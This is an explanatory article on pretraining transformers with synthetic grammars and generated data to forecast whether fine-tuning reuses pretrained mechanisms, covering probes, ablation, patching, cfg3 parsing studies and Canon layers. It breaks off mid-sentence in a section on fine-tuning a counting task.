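# Pretraining on synthetic grammars and generated languages to predict what fine-tuning will reuse

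## What a synthetic corpus lets a researcher know in advance

Researchers pretrain language models on synthetic text to study how they learn. A researcher writes a procedure that generates text, such as a small artificial grammar or a program that composes biographies of fictional people, and trains a model from scratch only on its output. The researcher then trains the same model on a second task and examines what happened to the mechanisms it learned in the first stage. This is relevant to commercial models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text and then adjust in a much shorter second stage. It is hard to tell from outside whether that second stage builds something new or redirects what was already there.

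A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or, in most synthetic work, single symbols) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Next-token pretraining starts from random weights and adjusts them to lower the cross-entropy loss,

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t),$$

which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually followed. Fine-tuning continues the optimisation from the pretrained weights, usually on less data and often towards a different kind of answer.

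The networks in these experiments are mostly transformers. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position and updates it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, transforms each position's vector separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes it as a communication channel that any later component can read.

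### A grammar small enough to work by hand

The data-generating process is the explicit probabilistic procedure that produces every training example. A common choice is a probabilistic context-free grammar, or PCFG. It has terminals, the symbols that make up the text, and nonterminals, which never appear in it. Each nonterminal has rules for what can replace it, and each rule has a probability. To produce a string, one begins with a start symbol and repeatedly replaces nonterminals, drawing a rule at random for each, until only terminals remain. The replacements form a tree whose leaves, read from left to right, are the string.

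Take a grammar with start symbol S and these rules:

- S becomes A B or B A, with probability 1/2 each.
- A becomes "a a" or "a b", with probability 1/2 each.
- B becomes "a b" with probability 1/4 or "b b" with probability 3/4.

Multiplying the probabilities along each tree gives seven possible strings.

| String | Probability via A B | Probability via B A | Number of a's |
|---|---|---|---|
| a a a b | 1/16 | 0 | odd |
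| a a b b | 3/16 | 0 | even |
| a b b b | 3/16 | 0 | odd |
| a b a b | 1/16 | 1/16 | even |
| a b a a | 0 | 1/16 | odd |
| b b a a | 0 | 3/16 | even |
| b b a b | 0 | 3/16 | odd |

Suppose a model has read "a b b". A always starts with a, so the second half, which starts with b, must come from B. The order was therefore A B, B turned into "b b", and the next token must be b. After "a b a", both orders are still possible. The string "a b a b" has total probability 2/16 and "a b a a" has 1/16, so the next token is b with probability 2/3.

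The next token is b with probability 1 after "a a a", 1/2 after "b b a" and 2/3 after "a b a", although all three beginnings have an a in third place. These probabilities depend on $q$, the probability, given the text so far, that A came first. If A came first, the third-place a belongs to a B that turned into "a b", so b follows. If B came first, the a belongs to an A, and b follows half the time. The probability of b is therefore $(1+q)/2$, with $q$ equal to 1, 0 and 1/3 in the three cases. Good prediction here amounts to inferring the hidden order of A and B in the tree and using that belief to forecast the next token.

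*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) likewise splits optimal prediction into two parts for hidden Markov models, which are generators that move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. The predictor needs the probabilities of the hidden states given the history (the belief state) and the next-token probabilities for each state. Transformers seem to represent belief states. An early experiment in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) found that a linear projection of a trained network's activations closely matched the fractal pattern that an ideal predictor's belief states would form.

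A researcher who knows the process that generated the corpus can also compute the lowest loss any model could reach. For the toy grammar, an ideal predictor averages about 2.69 bits per string, while one that uses only the position and the previous token cannot get below about 2.98. A network that scores under 2.98 must be using more of the context. Parley (2026) computed such values for a far larger grammar in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*. The optimal predictions for that grammar come from the inside-outside algorithm, a standard way of summing over all possible trees. The transformers' loss fell in steps that matched the losses of predictors using successively deeper rules. At each step, the hidden symbol that the matching predictor needs became readable from the activations.

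### From the process to a forecast

The inference that synthetic pretraining makes possible runs as follows.

1. The researcher works out from the process which hidden variables help to predict the text.
2. Measurements and interventions on the pretrained network check that it computes those variables, and locate the parts that do so.
3. The researcher writes the fine-tuning task as a function, either of those variables or of something else in the text.
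4. From this follows a forecast of reuse or of replacement.
5. The same measurements on the fine-tuned network test the forecast.

Here, a mechanism means the network parts that produce a given behaviour, together with the computation they carry out. Reuse means that the new behaviour after fine-tuning depends causally on a mechanism formed in pretraining. Replacement means that the behaviour depends on newly formed computation instead of the pretrained mechanism, which may remain in the network unused. In an intermediate case, fine-tuning leaves a capability intact and adds a small change to its output, called a wrapper. Further training on the original data, called reverse fine-tuning, can quickly bring such a capability back.

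Suppose fine-tuning teaches the toy model to read a whole string and name the order of A and B. The string "a b a b" has to be excluded because both orders produce it equally often. Each of the other six strings has only one possible order, which an ideal predictor can identify by the third token in five of them and by the fourth in "a b a a". The prediction is that fine-tuning will reuse the model's existing signal for the order, because it moves the weights in small steps from where pretraining left them, and the shortest route is to connect that signal to a new output. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern within a single training run on a formal language, where performance on several narrow tasks began to improve sharply once the network had learned the grammar and the constraints on which words go together. This is a correlation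 in time, but it is what one would expect if the narrow tasks draw on the general structure.

A second task is to say whether the number of a's is odd or even. Under either order, exactly half the probability falls on strings with an odd number, so knowing the order doesn't help, and an ideal next-token predictor never has to work out the parity. The forecast is therefore that fine-tuning will have to build new computation. This forecast is less secure than the first, because the number of a's is odd exactly when one of the two halves reads "a b" and the other does not. A network that happens to represent each half separately already has some of what it needs. Reuse can be partial in real cases too.

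### Probes, ablation and patching

Checking any of this requires access to the network's internals. A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on the activations to predict a chosen variable. For the toy grammar, one would collect the activations at the third token, label each with the true order of A and B, and fit the classifier. If the grammar has enough strings to hold some back, high accuracy on those strings shows that a weighted sum of the activations recovers the order. It doesn't show that the network uses the order, as Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) state explicitly in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. Nor does a failed probe show that the variable is absent, since the network may hold it in a form that no weighted sum can extract. The result also depends on which variable the researcher chooses, because "linear probing only surfaces what we look for", as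 Park (2026) writes in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*. Park trained transformers on geometry questions about 5,075 cities and could read the cities' coordinates from most of the networks, even though the networks' activations looked very different in other directions.

Ablation tests whether a behaviour needs a particular component. The researcher sets the component's output to zero, or to its average, and checks whether the behaviour survives. If the network can no longer name the order once an attention head is removed, the behaviour needed that head, at least in the network as it stands. But many components matter for almost every task. Li and Subramani used automated methods to find the components most important for each of six tasks in five public language models. Under one method, removing a task's own components lowered its accuracy by an average of only 0.7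 percentage points more than removing another task's components did. Under a second method, the gap was 5.4 points. The two methods' selections for the same task also overlapped less than one method's selections for two different tasks. Showing reuse by ablation therefore requires a control. In the toy case, removing the parts that carry the order should ruin order-naming but leave parity-naming intact.

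Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies an internal activation from the first run into the second. For example, "a a a" and "b b a" both end in a, but the next token is b with probability 1 after the first and 1/2 after the second. If copying one activation from the first run moves the second run's probability of b from 1/2 towards 1, that activation carries the information about order that determines the prediction. After fine-tuning, copying the same activation from "a a b b" to "b b a a" should switch the answer from B A to A B. If patching works at the same place in the network before and after fine-tuning, that is about the best evidence of reuse available. It still shows little about how the network computed the activation, and patching can create internal states that no natural input would produce.

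### One function, several algorithms

The main gap in the inference is between its first two steps. Data constrain the function a network learns (which outputs go with which inputs), but several algorithms can compute the same function. A table of the seven toy strings with their frequencies predicts exactly as well as a calculation of $q$. A network that had memorised the table might have no single signal for the order, in which case fine-tuning would have nothing to connect. Larger grammars have too many sentences to memorise in a table (Parley's has around $10^{16}$ of one tree shape alone), but a network could still learn other shortcuts.

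Li and colleagues trained language models to track three or five objects through a long series of reshufflings. Some networks combined neighbouring reshufflings into pairs, then pairs of pairs, doubling the span as they went deeper. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which eliminates half of the possible arrangements, and then identified the correct one among those left. Sometimes the order of the training examples alone determined which method a network learned. Networks that used the first method generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. The evidence comes from probes and patching, and Li and colleagues caution that the patterns they looked for are necessary but not sufficient for each algorithm.

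Their most useful result for forecasting is that an earlier training stage could change which method a network adopted. Networks that first learned to predict odd or even later adopted the odd-or-even method, while networks first trained to predict the next token in artificial documents, which had topics and used the same symbols, always adopted the other method.

An older and better-known example is now less certain. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that networks trained on the same fixed dataset learned different algorithms for modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) after small changes to their settings or starting weights. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined whole groups of neurons in the same released networks and found nearly identical flat discs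 where the two algorithms should have differed. They conclude that both kinds of network implement the same algorithm. The number of algorithms evidently depends on the level of analysis, so a researcher forecasting reuse has to specify the level at which the forecast applies.

Architecture and training time also affect how a network represents what it has inferred. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) mixed five hidden processes into one stream of tokens. Tracking every joint combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes ten, and the networks ended up using about ten. When the researchers made the processes depend on one another, the ten-dimensional representation lost predictive accuracy, but the networks still learned it first and only gradually added dimensions. If pretraining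 stops early, a network might therefore have nothing to reuse for a fine-tuning task that relies on those dependencies, even though a researcher can tell from the data-generating process that the information helps prediction.

### When the forecast fails

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used planetary orbits to test whether fine-tuning reuses a known hidden state. They generated the data from Newton's laws, with masses, relative positions and relative velocities as the hidden state. Their transformer, trained on 20 billion tokens of simulated orbits, predicted planets' positions in unfamiliar solar systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force, a simple function of the hidden state. Its force predictions were poor, and the formula that best described them changed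 from one sample of solar systems to the next.

A result on the board game Othello from the same work helps explain failures of this kind. Networks pretrained on lists of moves and then fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often produced a wrong board that had exactly the same legal next moves as the true one. Next-token prediction trains a network to keep the distinctions that change the next token, so the variable it learns can be coarser than the state the researcher had in mind. The first step of the inference has to allow for this difference.

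Two replies from February 2026 explain the orbit failure differently. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute it to the set-up. They trained transformers on simulated orbits and varied how many past positions the network could see. With two positions, a linear probe recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. With a hundred, the $R^2$ for the force dropped to about 0.9, but a probe could now recover the parameters of the orbit's ellipse with an $R^2$ of 0.998. The first network works roughly as Newton did, from forces, while the second fits a curve, as Kepler did. The second network predicted better over long stretches, so its accuracy did not reveal that the force was missing.

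*The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that the physics was in the pretrained network and that fine-tuning destroyed it. In its tests, a fixed linear probe on the untouched activations recovered physical quantities, including the inverse-square pattern of gravity, with correlations above 0.90 under unfamiliar conditions. Evaluation by fine-tuning could reduce the correlation to about 0.05. Results from Liu and colleagues weaken this argument, because the force could also be read out fairly well from their curve-fitting networks. A readout of that quality can be a by-product of some other calculation. But Internò and colleagues are right that a failed fine-tuning task alone cannot show whether the network never computed a variable or fine-tuning overwrote it, so researchers have to measure both before and after fine-tuning.

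Even when tasks clearly share a hidden variable, what a network learns by fine-tuning on one may not carry over to the others. Park pretrained a network on seven kinds of geometry question, all based on the same city coordinates, then fine-tuned it to add 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. When the fine-tuning questions were about angles, the network could also use the new cities to a significant degree in the other tasks, but when they were about distances, it could use the cities only for distances. The experiment tested new entities rather than a new task, but it is evidence against a simple rule that fine-tuning on one task will help other tasks that share its hidden variable.

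### Why web text does not allow the same inference

No one has the procedure that produced the text on the web, so no one can list its hidden variables or calculate the lowest loss a predictor could reach, or the loss of a predictor that ignores some variable. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that explaining how a transformer performs a task requires a known algorithm to compare it with. They chose grammars, including their deeply nested cfg3 family, because grammars have a textbook parsing algorithm.

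It is just as hard to establish that a task is new to a model pretrained on a web corpus. The toy corpus certainly contains no questions about the parity of the a's. A web corpus contains puzzles, spelling lessons and program code, so a model that learns to count letters in fine-tuning may already have learned to do so in pretraining, from text that a keyword search would miss. Park notes that in realistic settings the world, the data and the model are entangled and difficult to vary independently. In the toy grammar, a researcher can change only B's rule, from 1/4 and 3/4 to equal odds, retrain within minutes and check whether the probability the network gives to "A first" after "a b" falls from 2/3 to 1/2, as it should.

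## Deep context-free grammars and the parsing algorithm that transformers learn from them

A network could memorise the seven strings of the toy grammar. Allen-Zhu and Li designed the cfg3 family of grammars to rule out memorisation. Their study of these grammars, Part 1 of the series *Physics of Language Models*, first appeared in 2023 and then in a journal in 2025. It contains no fine-tuning, but it is relevant to forecasting because it is a detailed attempt to establish which mechanism a network forms in pretraining, and a forecast of reuse must start from such a mechanism.

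### The cfg3 grammars

Each of the main cfg3 grammars has seven levels. The start symbol is at level 1, the tokens are at level 7, and the levels in between hold nonterminals. Every level below the start symbol has three symbols, and every rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down. Six rounds of replacement therefore produce a string of $2^6 = 64$ to $3^6 = 729$ tokens. In cfg3f, the hardest of the five main grammars, each symbol has three or four rules, and the median string has 247 tokens.

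The small number of symbols makes these grammars hard to parse. With only three kinds of token, the same two or three tokens in a row can come from different nonterminals or straddle the boundary between two phrases. English is easier in this respect. In the grammar of the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with their parse trees, an adverb directly followed by an adjective always belongs to an adjective phrase. The Treebank grammar's sentences are also much shorter, averaging 28 symbols. A transformer with only 135,000 parameters learned a grammar taken from the Treebank well enough that about 95% of its output was grammatical, but networks of that size could not learn cfg3f.

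### Dynamic programming on a short string

The standard way to parse such strings is dynamic programming, which solves small sub-problems, stores the answers and combines them into answers to larger ones. Here the sub-problem is DP(i, j, a), which is true if the tokens from position i+1 to position j can come from symbol a. For rules with two symbols on the right, the recurrence is

$$\mathrm{DP}(k,j,a) = \bigvee_{a \to b\,c}\ \bigvee_{k<i<j} \big[\mathrm{DP}(k,i,b) \wedge \mathrm{DP}(i,j,c)\big].$$

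In words, a stretch of text can come from the symbol a if some rule turns a into b followed by c, and the stretch can be cut into a first part that can come from b and a second part that can come from c. A rule with three symbols on its right side needs two cuts.

The toy grammar shows how this works. S becomes A B or B A, A becomes "a a" or "a b", and B becomes "a b" or "b b". For the string "a b b b", the entries for nonterminals that come out true are these:

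| Positions | Text | True entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | a b | DP(0, 2, A) and DP(0, 2, B) |
| 2–3 | b b | DP(1, 3, B) |
| 3–4 | b b | DP(2, 4, B) |
| 1–4 | a b b b | DP(0, 4, S) |

The first two tokens could be an A or a B. The last two can only be a B, and S needs one of each, so the first two must be an A. This is local ambiguity, where a stretch of text has several readings until the rest of the string shows which one is correct. The entry for positions 2–3 is true but useless, because no tree for this string has a phrase there. Allen-Zhu and Li call the entries on the actual tree the "backbone", which here consists of DP(0, 2, A), DP(2, 4, B) and DP(0, 4, S). A cfg3 string, whose phrases vary in length, has far more useless entries. The computation needed to fill the whole table grows roughly with the cube of the string's length.

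Predicting the next token requires a second table. Let DP₂(j, a) be true if symbol a can come next after the first j tokens. Symbol a can come next if b can start after position i, b has a rule "c a", and the tokens from i+1 to j can form c. After "a b" in the toy grammar, DP₂(2, A) and DP₂(2, B) are both true, and a third token b leaves only B. Replacing true and false with probabilities gives the exact next-token distribution.

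Both tables require information about a phrase that ended at position i to reach position j, and in a transformer only attention can carry it there. If a network works this way, its activations at the end of a phrase should encode which nonterminal produced the phrase, and its attention should run from the end of one phrase to the end of the phrase before it.

### What the pretrained networks encode

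Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 (12 layers and 86 million parameters) on 4.9 billion tokens. They sampled new strings throughout training, so test strings almost never appeared in the training data. Besides the standard GPT-2, which marks each token with its absolute position, they trained versions whose attention depends on the distance between tokens. They trained each network only once.

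To test completion, they gave a network the first 50 tokens of a string, sampled the rest from its unaltered probabilities, and checked the result with a parser. Versions of GPT-2 with relative positions learned the cfg3 grammars well, while the standard GPT-2 fell behind on the two hardest. In a variant of cfg3i, an easier grammar, each terminal stands for a class of words, and the classes share words from a vocabulary of 90. The standard GPT-2 completed 70% of strings correctly on this variant, against 98% for a version with relative attention.

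A network could produce only grammatical strings and still produce them with the wrong frequencies. They therefore also estimated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true next-token probabilities $p^*$ and the network's $p$,

$$\sum_{t} p^*(t \mid x_{<i}) \log \frac{p^*(t \mid x_{<i})}{p(t \mid x_{<i})},$$

averaged over positions and 20,000 strings. It is zero when the two distributions agree. On the Treebank grammar, it was below 0.01 for the network with 135,000 parameters and about 0.001 for one with 1.3 million. On the cfg3 grammars, the frequency of each nonterminal at each position in the networks' output closely matched the true frequency, except for the standard GPT-2 on cfg3g and cfg3f.

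Memorisation can't explain these results. If 20,000 samples contain no repeats, the number of possible outputs is probably at least on the order of 20,000 squared, or 400 million. On cfg3f, the networks' samples contained no repeats even when compared by their hidden structure two levels above the tokens, so each network can probably produce more distinct patterns than it has parameters.

A linear probe on the last layer then tested whether the activations encode the nonterminals. For each token, the probe predicted the nonterminal above that token at each level of the tree. The table gives the probe's accuracy on cfg3f in percent. Level 6 is just above the tokens and level 2 just below the start symbol.

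| Level | Standard GPT-2 | Relative attention | Fixed uniform attention | DeBERTa | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| 5 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 98.2 | 99.6 | 49.9 |
| 4 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.8 | 96.3 | 44.6 |
| 3 | 88.4 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 84.0 | 59.1 |
| 2 | 85.9 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 77.5 | 68.6 |

The last column is a baseline for the others. A probe on an untrained network already scores 68.6% at level 2, probably because a token's position alone is a good clue to which of a few large phrases it belongs to. Training with relative attention adds about 25 points. DeBERTa, which learns to fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides, adds only nine, although it does slightly better than the GPT networks at levels 4 and 5. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the smaller gain to the training task, since a network can usually fill in a masked token by matching patterns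 in the twenty or so tokens around it, without working out the larger tree.

This probe could use activations from the whole string, including later tokens. A stricter probe used only the activation at the end of a phrase, or that activation and its immediate neighbours. It still recovered the nonterminal almost exactly for the GPT networks, so they store this information at or next to the end of the phrase, as dynamic programming requires.

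Attention also followed the predicted pattern. Attention weights depend strongly on distance, so the researchers subtracted the average weight for each distance. The remainder was largest for tokens at the ends of phrases and fell sharply one token to either side. From the end of one phrase, attention went mostly to the nearest earlier phrase end, both at the same level of the tree and at other levels. The first table needs the same-level links, and the second needs the links between levels.

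### How far this establishes an algorithm

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the networks "largely mimic dynamic programming", but they don't claim to have found a particular program. A program can fill the table's entries in many orders, skip useless ones, and split three-symbol rules into pairs in different ways. They estimate that the number of possible implementations grows exponentially with the length of the string. They observed the parts common to all of them, which are the backbone entries and the routes between them.

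None of these measurements intervenes on a trained network, so they leave open whether its predictions depend on the encoded tree or on the attention pattern. In one control network, attention is fixed and uniform. Each head averages over a set number of preceding tokens, from 1 up to 255, whatever those tokens are, so no head can single out the end of a phrase. Yet the probe recovers the nonterminals from this network as well as from the one with relative attention, so a network can encode the tree without the attention pattern that seemed to indicate the algorithm. The uniform-attention network did complete strings less accurately, so content-dependent attention does help in some way.

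Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, gave a theoretical construction of a transformer that carries out the full inside-outside algorithm. Each layer handles phrases of one length, so the transformer needs nearly twice as many layers as the sentence has words. It also needs one attention head per nonterminal in each layer. For a Treebank grammar with 1,600 nonterminals and sentences of about 25 words, it would need 50 layers with 1,600 heads each, while the masked language model BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each. By keeping only the most useful nonterminals and compressing their probabilities, they cut the heads per layer to 15, but a standard score for agreement with the correct trees fell from about 79 to 71 out of 100. They also found that masked language models trained on artificial English encode probabilities similar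 to those the algorithm computes. This is consistent with DeBERTa's poor results on cfg3f, because English trees are much easier to recover from local patterns than cfg3f's trees.

On the same schedule, a median cfg3f string would need nearly 500 layers. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks have 12, so they must organise the work differently. They might work through the tree level by level instead of by phrase length. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer can do this with a number of layers proportional to the grammar's depth. The construction's attention depends only on position, which fits the surprising success of uniform attention. But the proof covers only grammars in which each symbol's rules all have the same length, and the number of neurons grows with the number of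 possible tree shapes. Cfg3 grammars mix the two lengths. If every symbol had rules of both lengths, six rounds of replacement would allow about $10^{88}$ shapes. So a trained network can't be using this construction on cfg3f, and must be using a shortcut that nobody has yet described.

There is also evidence that networks only approximate the parsing algorithm. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) trained a small transformer on nested parentheses and tested it on long inputs that were rare in training, chosen so that the correct next-token distribution was always the same. The error stayed low when they made the input longer without nesting it more deeply, but grew when they added levels of nesting. A true parser would handle both. Tests on cfg3 can't reveal this weakness because all its trees have the same depth. When forecasting fine-tuning, it is therefore safest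 to assume that the pretrained network has learned a parser that works on trees like those in its training data.

### How networks learn to parse

Training may not find a parser even if one would lower the loss. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) offers an account of how training does find one. It uses a version of the Random Hierarchy Model in which the shape of the tree varies, with randomly drawn rules of length two or three. The network receives a string and must predict the symbol at the root of the string's tree.

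Their explanation is that pairs or triples of neighbouring tokens that come from the same nonterminal have the same correlation with the top symbol. A learner can group them by that correlation, treat each group as a new symbol, and repeat the procedure one level up. Local ambiguity adds noise, because three tokens in a row may be a single phrase, or a two-token phrase followed by the start of the next, but with enough examples the learner can use the correlations to tell these cases apart. The theory predicts that the number of training examples needed grows as a power of the number of rules and of the vocabulary size. Both convolutional networks and transformers needed about the predicted number.

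This adds a condition to inferring the learned mechanism from the data. The hidden variable must help with the task, and the data must also contain correlations simple enough for training to pick up. Earlier work on the fixed-shape version of the model, cited by Parley and colleagues, found that learning becomes practically impossible when the rules are adjusted to remove those correlations, even though the hidden tree is as useful as before.

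Their task gives the network the top symbol as a label, which pretraining does not. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) applies the same line of theory to next-token prediction on fixed-shape grammars, building on an account in which networks learn the hierarchy one layer at a time. Allen-Zhu and Li's probes show something similar on cfg3. In one training run, the probe on the standard GPT-2 reached 99.5% at level 6 after 2,500 of 100,000 steps, but only 68.7% at level 2, about the same as for a random network on cfg3f. Level 2 rose to 80.5% by step 50,000.

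Schulz and colleagues report a different pattern. They study subgrammars, the parts of a grammar that generate everything below a given nonterminal. They prove that the divergence between the true distribution and the network's is a sum over the top-level subgrammars $A_1, \dots, A_k$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)_{A_i},$$

where each term is the network's divergence on text from that subgrammar, averaged over the contexts in which it appears. The same formula applies again inside each subgrammar. Recursion multiplies the errors. In a grammar where S becomes "x" with probability $p$ and "S and S" otherwise, the total divergence is proportional to $1/(2p-1)$, provided that the network treats S the same way in every context. It is four times as large at $p = 0.6$ as at $p = 0.9$.

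In experiments by Schulz and colleagues, small transformers improved on all subgrammars at once instead of learning the simple ones first. They suggest that earlier work found learning in stages because it used grammars without recursion and predicted only the last token of each string. Predicting only the last token can't be the whole explanation, since Allen-Zhu and Li's networks predicted every token and still learned the lower levels first. The size of the grammars may matter more, since Schulz and colleagues used very small ones, which the networks had ample capacity to learn all at once.

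They also tried pretraining on one subgrammar before moving to the full grammar, which comes close to testing reuse. They trained 30 networks from different random starting weights on a grammar that resembles Python code, and 30 more that spent the first part of their training on a subgrammar. They then compared the activations of networks within each group using centered kernel alignment, a similarity measure that ignores how individual neurons are arranged. In two-layer networks, after 20 epochs on the subgrammar and 45 on the full grammar, similarity across the attention layers was 0.303 on strings from the full grammar and 0.348 on strings from the subgrammar, compared with 0.249 and 0.288 without the first stage. The feed-forward layers did not become more alike.

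The effects of the first stage thus persisted through the second, and the networks also kept their accuracy on the subgrammar whether its text came at the start, middle or end of the full strings. We would expect both results if the networks reused what they learned in the first stage, but they don't prove reuse. Training all 30 networks on the same small task may simply have made them more similar at the start of the second stage, and nobody ablated the subgrammar mechanism to see whether performance on the full grammar depended on it. The practical benefit was also small, as subgrammar pretraining lowered the final loss in two-layer networks but not in four-layer ones.

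### A switch between correct and faulty text

Allen-Zhu and Li also pretrained networks on text with errors. In one version, each token had a 15% chance of being replaced by a random one. In two others, they altered nonterminals one level above the tokens, either at random or by a fixed substitution, and generated the text from the altered symbols. They introduced errors into between 10% and 100% of the training strings.

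They then gave the networks the beginning of a string with random errors added and checked whether the continuation was correct for the error-free original. Networks pretrained on clean text succeeded about 30% of the time. Networks that had seen errors in pretraining reached 79% with random token errors, 82% with random changes to nonterminals and 60% with fixed substitutions. Results were similar whether all the training strings had errors or only a tenth of them did.

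These high scores required sampling at low temperature, which favours the most probable token at each step. At temperature 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, the networks mostly continued correctly after a correct beginning but always made further errors after a faulty one. When given no beginning, they produced faulty strings about as often as these appeared in the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li describe this behaviour as a "mode switch".

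An ideal predictor would do the same. Whether a string contains errors is a hidden variable of the data-generating process, just like the order of A and B in the toy grammar. Clean training strings contain no errors, so a single error shows that the string is faulty and that more errors will follow. In faulty strings with random token errors, one replacement in three restores the original token, so about one token in ten is wrong, and the chance of 200 tokens in a row without an error is less than one in a billion. But at any single step an error is less likely than a correct token, so choosing the most probable token each time gives correct text. The network can therefore still apply the grammar in faulty mode, but its output shows this only at low temperature.

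Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that instruction fine-tuning may be necessary to keep a network in the correct mode at high temperatures, but they did not test this. Under the framework of the previous section, since the network already separates the two modes, fine-tuning on correct continuations should mainly change how it responds to signs of error and leave its knowledge of both the grammar and the errors intact. This change would be a wrapper, so reverse fine-tuning on the mixed corpus should quickly bring back the faulty mode.

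The forecast changes if pretraining contained no errors, because fine-tuning then has no such signal to redirect. Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.2 of the series, describes a comparable case from Part 2.2, which used school mathematics. A network pretrained only on error-free solutions did not learn to correct its mistakes. Fine-tuning a small number of added parameters could not teach it to, and fine-tuning the whole network worked only when it lasted about as long as pretraining. Correcting mistakes in a calculation is a different skill from continuing a damaged string, but the result supports the general idea that what a short fine-tuning stage can achieve depends on what the network learned in pretraining.

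### Canon layers: from synthetic grammars to web text

The success of uniform attention on cfg3 also led to a change in transformer architecture. If averaging over recent tokens works this well, standard attention may be an inefficient way to pass information between neighbouring tokens. Suppose a text contains "A B" and later A again, and the network has to predict B. The first A can't carry information about B, because a token only receives information from earlier positions. So one attention layer typically has to copy A's identity onto the B next to it before a second layer can look for a token preceded by A. In a copying test with 500 tokens, a one-layer transformer needed activation vectors of at least 128 numbers, while 16 were enough for a two-layer transformer.

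Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.1 of the series, added a cheap direct connection, the Canon layer. It adds to the activation at each position a weighted sum of the activations at that position and the three before it:

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{s=0}^{3} w_s \odot h_{t-s}.$$

The network learns the four weight vectors $w_s$, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A network can have Canon layers at up to four places in each transformer block. Canon layers at all four places add less than half a percent to the parameters of a small GPT-2. A one-layer transformer with these layers passes the copying test with vectors of 16 numbers.

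Allen-Zhu compared architectures on five synthetic pretraining tasks, one of which used cfg3f and two harder grammars, cfg3j and cfg3k, with strings of up to 1,000 tokens. Canon layers measurably improved performance on the grammars. They helped much more on a task that requires following a chain of links through the text, where they let transformers follow chains two to four times as long. Among models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, a typical scale for academic work, most differences between architectures were indistinguishable from noise. Changing only the random starting weights or the order of the data could move benchmark scores by 2 to 4 percentage points.

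Part 4.2, dated December 2025, repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on a trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text (two trillion for some of the smallest). Each run at 8 billion parameters cost about $100,000. Sixteen of the models were transformers, half of them with Canon layers. The table shows the best percentage accuracy after a trillion tokens on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem solving.

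| Parameters | Standard transformer | With Canon layers | Training tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 44.5 | 47.0 | about 25% |
| 3 billion | 53.2 | 56.1 | about 32% |
| 8 billion | 60.6 | 62.4 | about 28% |

The last column shows how much sooner the model with Canon layers reached the standard model's final score. Averaged over 13 benchmarks, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best standard run at every size. The models with Canon layers also used a reduced form of position encoding, so the comparison measures the combined effect of both changes. Allen-Zhu varied the learning rate instead of repeating runs with new random seeds, but the advantage appeared in all eight matched pairs of runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Experiments on networks with fewer than 100 million parameters had correctly predicted which architecture would learn better from web text.

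Experiments on synthetic data could not predict which skills web text would teach. Allen-Zhu gave the models three people's birth years, told them that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years gives 33% accuracy, and almost every model stayed close to that. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. Small networks learn to follow such links when a synthetic corpus supplies many examples, but a trillion tokens of web text barely taught these models to do so. Allen-Zhu therefore recommends adding such examples to the pretraining data early, instead of leaving them to a later stage. The 64 runs did not test that advice, since they measured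 the models before any fine-tuning.

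## Fine-tuning on a new counting task after pretraining on grammar strings

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues attached simple questions to strings from a grammar similar to cfg3, then fine-tuned networks on one of those questions. By varying how often that question appeared in pretraining, they controlled whether a network would have a useful ability for fine-tuning to build on. They conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters what a network learned in pretraining and usually just adds a wrapper. Their evidence is good at low learning rates but weaker at high ones.

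### Capabilities and their relevance

Jain and colleagues split each input $x$ into an identifier, which specifies the task, and the data $x_d$ to which the task applies. A capability is a function $f$ from data to answers. A network $M$ possesses it if, for every input with the right identifier, some layer $l$ satisfies

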